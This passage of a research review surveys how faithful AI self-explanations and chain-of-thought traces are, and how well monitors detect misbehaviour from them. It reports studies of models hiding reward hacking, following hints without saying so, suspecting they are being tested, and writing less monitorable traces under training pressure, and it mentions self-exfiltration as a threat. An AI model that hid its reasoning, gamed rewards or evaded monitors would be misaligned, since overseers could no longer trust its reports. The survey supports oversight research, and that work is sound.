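|---|---|---|
| The rebuilt activation is close to the original | The description helps to identify the activation | Whether any particular claim is true |
| A reader compares the description with the prompt | Claims about the prompt | Claims about the model's processing |
| A theme recurs at nearby tokens | The theme is probably relevant to the text | Whether the model uses it |
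| Researchers edit the description and steer the model | The edited content can affect the answer | Whether the original state was a plan, a belief or something else |
| Researchers trace the computation | A claim about how the model reached this answer | Whether it works the same way elsewhere |
| Researchers find matching training data | A claim about where the behaviour came from | How the model produces it |

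Claims about a model's beliefs are especially hard to check. In the scenario where a model can blackmail Kyle, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, though it never wrote this in the conversation examined. Signs of this suspicion were more common in safety tests than in ordinary conversations, and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary conversations, but that state might represent artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a test rather than a belief about being tested.

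They argue that independent checks are missing where the tool is most needed, such as for hidden motives. This is too pessimistic, because a test they suggest themselves could also be used on a suspected motive. Researchers would edit the characterising part of a description, turn the edit into a steering direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. This would test what the state does, even if it couldn't settle whether "belief" or "motive" is the right word for it.

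Autoencoders can also help find a hidden motive that researchers have planted in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. AI agents with an autoencoder could discover the motive without access to the training data.

These descriptions are less useful for explaining ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors an autoencoder's descriptions and asked them to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They did no better than predictors that read only the conversation. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. The descriptions may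 therefore omit causal claims more often than they make false ones.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, obtained a similar result with hints. A judge read a description and decided whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of their improvements to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Their autoencoders did better at revealing what a model had recognised. For example, Qwen3-8B usually identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay.

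Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final stage of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge could check only claims about the text, so this reward doesn't directly address false claims about what an activation does.

### Training models to report measured facts

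Another approach is to measure a fact about a network and then train a model to report it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for three kinds of question: which inputs activate a feature, how replacing an activation affects the answer, and how removing a hint from the prompt affects it.

For example, the model under study completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace one of its activations with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, and to what. They then train an explainer to predict the outcome. If q is the question and T(M, q) is the measured result for model M, the loss is

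−log p(T(M, q) | q)

The correct report depends on how M works, unlike when a model learns to imitate people's explanations. If two models give the same answers but respond differently to the replacement, their explainers must learn different reports.

The following table shows how often explainers of Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right report:

| Explainer | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
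|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 5% | 9% |

These two tasks come closer to what Šekrst and Geld want, because the reports concern the effects of an activation or a hint. When the task is to describe the inputs that activate a feature, the target is still a separate measurement, but it identifies only when the feature is active, not what the feature does. The measurements can also be poor. On one test of how well a description predicts when a feature is active, the labels used as correct answers scored 43 out of 100, while the explainer trained on them scored 45.

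Li and colleagues attribute part of the success to privileged access, since models generally explained themselves better than they explained other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that a model already works with its own kind of activations, while a different model has to learn to translate them. The results for features fit this explanation well. Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as accurately as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, but improved when the researchers first taught it to convert the smaller model's activations into its own.

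Whether these explainers count as explaining themselves depends partly on the definition. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) generally excludes separate networks trained to interpret a model's activations, which would rule out an autoencoder's verbalizer. But Li and colleagues also kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so they acknowledge that this isn't strictly self-explanation.

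Even a report that matches the measured fact may not come from the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report the activity of one of their own neurons. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers set the neuron to a different value, the reports often did not reflect the change. The models had learned to infer the neuron's usual value from other signals, which the researchers call causal bypass. In the lending example, a model could learn to report d by reading the applicant's debts in the prompt, and its reports would be accurate until someone changed d directly.

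Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also training the models on randomly altered values, where a report was correct only if it gave the altered value. This also made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the models' ability to report values did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

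## What unfaithful explanations can do for people who use the answer

Most people who ask a model for an explanation want to know whether to use its answer, and have little interest in its activations. Sarkar, who denies that models can explain themselves, gives the example of a program that writes spreadsheet formulas. Its users need to know what a formula does, and an explanation of the underlying language model might only confuse them.

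An unfaithful explanation might still be useful. It could contain a good argument for the answer, give people a simplified understanding of the model, or prompt them to consider a point they had missed. These benefits depend on different conditions, which often aren't met.

### Checking an argument on its merits

A justification can support an answer without having caused it, so a reader who can check the argument doesn't need to know where it came from. The clearest case is a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. If the proof passes, mathematicians can accept it without knowing how anyone found the steps, even if a language model wrote them.

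A medical rationale is harder to check. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, but explains it with textbook medicine. Some researchers consider such explanations valuable because they help doctors understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues reply that doctors may trust them too much, and that they can hide systematic errors. For example, the model may go wrong when a patient only superficially resembles an earlier case, and a doctor could not tell this from the textbook explanation.

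The doctor may also be unable to check every premise. She can compare the stated symptoms with her patient's, but she may have to rely on the model's description of what a clinical trial found. Citations help only partly, because a source that seems to support a wrong answer doesn't protect the reader from accepting it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. They also rated whether the sources it cited supported its answers. When they judged that at least one source did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole change.

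People do better when they have all the information they need in front of them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each person saw ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. The explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. People corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers with explanations and 27.5% without them.

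The same researchers found no such benefit when they asked 100 people to find the missing panel in visual patterns. People who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers. This was the lowest rate of any group that had help from an AI, although the differences between these groups weren't statistically significant. In a smaller study with similar puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

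A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question states its premises in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. It's harder to check a verbal description of a visual pattern. But even on the LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

### Idealisation in science

Another defence of unfaithful explanations is that science also uses deliberate misrepresentations, called idealisations. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas using a model in which the molecules do not interact, although real molecules do. The van der Waals equation accounts for these interactions and is more accurate, but the ideal gas law is close enough in many conditions, and scientists know when it fails.

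In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends explanation tools such as LIME by comparing them to the ideal gas law. To explain one decision by a complex model, LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Critics object that this sum works nothing like the original model and sometimes disagrees with it, so it can only rationalise the decision. Fleisher replies that the ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and makes some wrong predictions, yet people who learn it understand gases better.

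He lists three signs that a falsehood is an idealisation and not a mere mistake:

- Simplification. It makes the account simple enough for people to follow.
- Flagging. It shows that something makes no important difference, as the gas law does by setting the effect of molecular interactions to zero.
- Focus. It removes some real causes so that another is easier to see. For example, one model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours.

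None of these signs is conclusive, since it's easy to invent a simple model that is obviously false. Fleisher also expects a good idealised model to fit the evidence and make useful predictions.

Fleisher's argument excuses explanations that misstate the form of a model's calculation or leave out influences that barely affect the decision, but not explanations that name the wrong cause. *SIDEs* (2024) gives an example from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. The modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This made the calculation easier but shifted too much of the blame from roads to farms, and they later removed the assumption. Fleisher himself says that if a lender tells an applicant her income was too low, her income must really have driven the decision.

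By this standard, "I estimated about 92 and worked out that the last digit was 5" is a reasonable idealisation of how Claude added 36 and 59, but "I carried the 1" isn't, because it describes a different method and readers aren't told not to take it literally.

LIME fits its formula to the model's responses, so users can measure how closely the two agree. A model's self-explanation usually comes with no such measurement, so Fleisher's defence doesn't cover it until someone has tested it, for instance by checking whether it helps readers predict the model. Fleisher acknowledges that even tools like LIME often give different answers about which features mattered most.

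### The case for actionability

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that researchers should judge self-explanations partly by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. They propose three uses.

Unfaithful explanations can be useful in three ways. They can translate technical results for people who aren't experts. For example, a tool might calculate how much each factor contributed to a decision, and a language model could then describe the result in plain words. They can also support a human decision. A model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Finally, they can widen a discussion, with different models generating arguments for different positions.

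Herrewijnen and colleagues describe self-explanations as "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". But they also write that actionability complements faithfulness and can't replace it, and that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". If that is right, it is hard to see how explanations of doubtful faithfulness could be highly actionable.

The two statements are compatible only if they concern different kinds of claim. "This patient's rash could be measles, so check whether she has been vaccinated" is about the patient, so a doctor can safely act on it if it is medically sound, even if the model diagnosed measles for some other reason. "I ruled out measles because she has been vaccinated" is a claim about the model. If it's false, someone who uses it to decide when to trust the model could be badly misled.

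Their statement about safety is therefore too strong for the second and third uses, which need sound arguments but not faithful ones. It is right about the first, because a translation of a technical result is useless if it changes the result. Herrewijnen and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend verifying the translation separately. They also suggest that developers and regulators could use self-explanations to audit automated decisions and find faults in them, which also requires faithfulness. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, then reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the report would look for a fault in detection when the fault was in classification.

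It would help if models made clear which kind of claim they were making. Sarkar suggests that a model asked for an explanation should say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. He cites evidence that people read and reason better when a text prompts them with questions, but he doesn't test the disclaimer. Attaching the same disclaimer to every explanation would also be misleading, because some self-explanations do help people predict what a model will do.

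### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

These uses all assume that people can tell good arguments from bad ones. Several experiments have tested this by giving people AI answers, some right and some wrong, and varying what came with them. The table shows how often people accepted the answers in two of these studies:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
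| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| With an argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| With the model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The questions were ones that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When the answer was wrong, they also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

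In Kim and colleagues' study, sources had a better effect, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. This seems to conflict with the study of physicians, but the two studies used different sources. Kim and colleagues' were real and tended to be accurate, so they could contradict a wrong answer. The physicians accepted more wrong advice when they judged that the source supported it. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

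Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model's answers to four of the problems were wrong. The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25 and paid them a bonus for each correct judgement.

They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures are less clear. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4. When people saw the answer alone, 47.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong. That share was lower with every kind of explanation, and lowest, at 40.9%, with arguments for and against. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of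 4 or 7 points between groups could easily be due to chance.

A different model wrote the one-sided explanations after the AI's answer was fixed. Yet people said that 83.0% of these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces the AI wrote while reaching it. People may therefore treat a good justification as a causal explanation even when it can't be one.

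Arguments on both sides can also confuse people who already know the answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. Arguments for a wrong answer raised the answer's average rating by about 0.45 points, and arguments against a right answer lowered it by more than a point. Even arguments for a right answer lowered its rating slightly, perhaps because they made an obvious answer seem to need defending.

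When people read both arguments, the average rating gap between right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on questions about social situations, and from 1.9 to 1.5 on general ones. Right answers still scored higher, and the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants. But two-sided explanations may help people who can't solve a problem and harm those who would have been right without help, which is a reason to test them on each group of users before recommending them.

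The effects can be larger when someone designs the explanations to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), such explanations lowered people's accuracy in judging news headlines by 14 percentage points compared with no feedback.

These studies mostly measured whether explanations helped people judge answers, not whether the explanations were faithful. Faithfulness alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can accurately describe reasoning that is wrong but persuasive. But an unfaithful explanation can hide a bad basis for an answer, such as a guess, behind a plausible argument. A reader who knew the model had guessed would probably check the answer.

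### Research that relies on chains of thought as explanations

Even researchers sometimes use explanations in ways that require them to be faithful. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. They gave GPT-4o extracts from each paper and used it to classify how the paper treated the reasoning.

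In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the chain of thought being an accurate account of the model's computation. This included 18.6% that relied on it in their methods, for example to diagnose a model's errors, and 3.1% that relied on it for safety or oversight. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but didn't base their main claims on it. The proportion that relied on it did not decline over the period.

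Reliance was more common in some high-stakes fields, occurring in 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots, compared with 3 of 13 in law and finance. The researchers checked the papers in these fields more carefully, but the numbers are small. The survey covers only research papers, so it doesn't show how often hospitals or lenders make the same assumption. It also didn't test whether the reasoning in each paper was faithful, so some papers may have been right about their own models, though they would still need to demonstrate it.

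### A rejected loan application

Suppose a 23-year-old woman applies for a loan. She earns £2,500 a month and pays £1,100 a month on existing debts. The lender's policy is to reject anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. Its model rejects her and generates the explanation that her payments are 44% of her income, which is over the limit. In fact, the model does not use this ratio and rejects almost everyone under 25.

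The explanation is false about the model, but she can still use it to answer some of her questions. She can divide 1,100 by 2,500 and see that the policy does support the rejection on these figures. She can also check whether the figures are right. If they include £200 a month for a loan she has already repaid, her payments are really £900, or 36% of her income. The stated reason for rejecting her then no longer holds, and she can ask a member of staff to reconsider.

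Now suppose the figures are correct, but the claim about what caused the decision is false. Acting on that claim, she uses her savings to pay off the loan that costs her £200 a month. Her ratio again falls to 36%, but the model rejects her a second time because she is still 23.

| Her question | Can the explanation answer it? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lender's policy support the rejection? | Yes | Compare the figures with the policy |
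| Has the lender made a mistake about my debts? | It shows which figures to check | Compare them with bank records |
| Would paying off a loan get me approved? | No | Run the model with lower debt payments |
| Would the decision change if I were older? | No | Run the model with only the age changed |

The explanation doesn't mention age, so she would naturally assume it made no difference. Only someone who can run the model can check whether it did, and they may need to run each version of the input several times if the model's answers vary.

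The policy justifies rejecting her but not treating her differently from older applicants. If the lender approves 40-year-olds whose payments are also 44% of their income, it isn't applying its limit to them. Someone would have to compare the lender's decisions on applicants of different ages with similar finances to discover this.

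## What unfaithful reasoning traces can tell an overseer

The rejected applicant sees one explanation and can't tell from it whether her age mattered. Suppose the lender's model also writes a reasoning trace before each decision, and an auditor can read all the traces. The auditor wants to know whether age caused a particular rejection. A trace can help answer that even if it misdescribes the rest of the decision, as long as traces for rejections caused by age differ reliably enough from traces for other rejections.

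Suppose age caused 100 of the model's last 1,000 rejections. The model's reasoning traces cite age for only 40 of those 100 rejections. They also cite it for 9 of the other 900, where age made no difference.

| | Trace cites age | Trace doesn't cite age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age caused the rejection | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Something else caused it | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

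Before the auditor reads a trace, the chance that age caused the rejection is 10%. If the trace cites age, the chance rises to 40/49, or 82%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 60/951, or 6.3%. Bayes' theorem gives the same results as odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × p(trace | age was the cause) / p(trace | age was not the cause)

A mention of age multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.01 = 40, while the absence of a mention multiplies them by 0.60/0.99 ≈ 0.61. The absence is strong evidence only if the model's traces rarely omit age. If they mentioned age in 95 of the 100 cases, a trace that didn't mention it would lower the chance to about 0.6%.

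The auditor also benefits from reading many traces. If the omissions are independent, the chance that the traces for ten age-based rejections all leave out age is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Once she has found a few traces that cite age, she can change applicants' ages and run the model again to test her suspicion. This advantage disappears for a rare act, such as an AI agent deleting a company's backups, because there may be only one trace to read.

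### Monitorability without complete faithfulness

Monitorability is how well a monitor, often another language model, can detect a property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning trace or other outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* why OpenAI concentrates on monitorability. A monitor can miss the property if the trace lacks the relevant information or presents it in a form the monitor can't understand. But the trace doesn't have to be completely faithful. A model doing long multiplication may not write that 2×2=4, but a monitor that already knows this can still follow the working.

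They conclude that faithfulness matters only as far as it affects monitorability, since complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and may be impossible to measure. The multiplication example supports this only weakly, because most definitions of faithfulness already let a text omit such a trivial step. The auditor's case is stronger support, because most of the traces for age-based rejections omit the deciding factor but still help her find those rejections.

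A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models a piece of code, another model's analysis of its security, and the correct answer, and asked the jury to grade the analysis. For analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the jury's grades matched human grades 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. The jury unanimously accepted the false claim in one analysis that null characters embedded in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. This could not happen, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

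Judging technical reasoning is harder than noticing that a trace cites someone's age, so the result doesn't mean monitors will fail at simpler questions. It is also weak evidence about whether faithful traces are easy to monitor, because Li and colleagues had only partial evidence that the traces were faithful. In their other case study, a monitor correctly detected when an authority's hint had changed an answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success didn't show that the trace had helped.

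### Necessity and propensity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations. It recommends monitoring traces as an additional layer of safety and gives two reasons why incriminating reasoning may appear in them.

A network can't complete a long series of dependent steps without writing some of them down. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms, such as an AI system secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, would require this kind of planning.

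The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models that exploited flaws in their training have written "Let's hack", and one kind of trace reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Reinforcement learning on final results may preserve this tendency because it doesn't reward the model for how the trace looks. The trace can therefore contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

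Neither reason makes a trace with no signs of misbehaviour strong evidence that the model behaved well. If a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, some of that reasoning will be in the text, but the incriminating part may not be. Some dangerous actions also require little reasoning, especially when people have already trusted a model with important tasks.

Dhoot tested the argument from necessity in the study of eleven models that followed simple hints without mentioning them. A simple hint states an answer, while a complex hint takes work to use. For example, a complex hint might give the correct option as the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

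When given simple hints, GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint, the largest gap of any model. With complex hints, the largest gap was only 5 points, for Qwen3-32B, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast in Google's Gemini models. Experiments with simple hints may therefore exaggerate how often a monitor would miss an influence that takes work to use. But Dhoot's results don't show why models rarely followed the complex hints. The gaps would be small if models couldn't do the extra work without writing it out, but also if they could and didn't try.

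Most of the models needed to write out their working to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. In further tests with five families of complex hint, models that followed a hint failed to mention it less than 30% of the time, even when they could have worked it out without writing out the steps. This is evidence that models tend to mention the hints they use, but Dhoot warns that this tendency could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

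### How developers measure it

OpenAI assesses its new models with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did. There are three types of test:

- Intervention. Researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process. The task has few valid solutions, such as a problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
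- Outcome property. The monitor has to detect something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The score, g-mean², depends on the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of other cases it correctly clears. In its basic form, it is their product:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

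If monitors are scored by multiplying sensitivity by specificity, one that flags every trace scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags every trace citing age scores 0.40 × 0.99 ≈ 0.40. Swapping the second monitor's two rates would leave its score unchanged but make its flags very different as evidence. A mention of age would then raise the probability that age was the cause only from 10% to 15%, while silence would lower it to 0.3%. Developers should therefore publish both rates, because the product doesn't show whether a flag or the absence of one is more informative.

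Chance can also distort the score. In the intervention tests, Guan and colleagues run each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. They originally kept every question on which the target behaviour became more common, including those where it did so by luck and there was no influence for a monitor to detect. They now use 60% of the runs to select questions and the rest to score the monitor. This correction showed that an apparent fall in monitorability late in one model's training was an artefact.

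*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a method that takes less effort, in which a language model rates each trace for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A well-argued rationalisation could score highly on both, so these ratings can't replace tests in which researchers know what influenced the model.

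In the most important recent result, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces are substantially less monitorable than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that could read the traces still did much better than those that saw only the models' actions and final answers. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. When Astra's traces were as long as Sol's, the gap was much smaller.

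On two tests, a gap remained even for long traces. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. Astra cited the opinion in its final answers more often than its predecessor did, so a monitor that read only the traces would have missed useful evidence.

Astra may write less because it needs written reasoning for fewer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how long people take to solve the mathematics problems that each model can solve half the time without written reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning that it did need to write down, and judged it better aligned than its predecessor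 overall.

### What each kind of unfaithfulness still supports

Barez and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful and describe what a reader can still conclude from each:

| Failure | Example | How to detect it | What the trace is still worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | A hint determines the answer, but the trace argues for it on other grounds | Change the hint and run the model again | Actively misleading: it describes a process that didn't determine the answer |
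| Silent error correction | The trace calculates a triangle's side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13 | Look for inconsistent steps | Partly useful: the answer is correct, but the stated route may be wrong |
| Latent shortcut | A memorised pattern supplies the answer, but the trace derives it step by step | Examine the network's internal workings | Incomplete but not false: useful once someone has validated it |

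This is a sensible ranking for someone who wants an explanation of one answer, but an overseer may need a different one. Even a misleading trace can provide evidence of bias when she compares it with many others. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview job candidates. They changed only the name on each CV, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Models almost never mention such biases in their traces. But the names changed how often the model used certain justifications, and these justifications affected its decisions. For example, describing a candidate as overqualified made a rejection more likely.

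An overseer could compare traces for the same CV under different names and check whether the model used a damaging justification more often for some names than for others. No single trace would reveal this pattern. She would be using the traces as data about the model's behaviour, without accepting the reasons they give.

A latent shortcut may be more dangerous to an overseer than the table suggests, because the trace can be coherent yet contain no sign of it. This matters little if the shortcut is a memorised sum, but a great deal if it is a rule against young applicants. Barez and colleagues say that only examining the network can detect a latent shortcut. However, when the shortcut depends on a known factor such as age, changing that factor and running the model again would also expose it. A silent correction is easier to notice, and it shows the overseer that some of the computation is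 missing from the text.

### Training pressure on traces

Suppose the lender penalises the model for citing age but does nothing to change its decisions. The model might then cite age in only 2 of the 100 age-based rejections and in none of the other 900. If a trace didn't mention age, the chance that age caused the rejection would be 98/998, or 9.8%. The auditor would have learned almost nothing from reading it, since the chance was 10% before she did.

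Strong pressure on traces had this effect in the experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues warn that pressure can also be indirect. Rewarding a model for answers that look good may change its traces, because the same network writes both. Publishing traces could also create pressure, if developers respond to embarrassing ones by training models to write traces that look safe. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation about publishing them. They suggest that if a model becomes less monitorable during training, its developer might use an earlier version.

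Developers can also apply this pressure by mistake. In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the traces of several models during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough such pressure would reduce monitorability. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

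Anthropic has made similar mistakes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The article acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitoring reasoning traces, but warns that a misleading trace can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake. It also warns that later models could partly inherit the problem if developers use the affected models to teach them how to reason.
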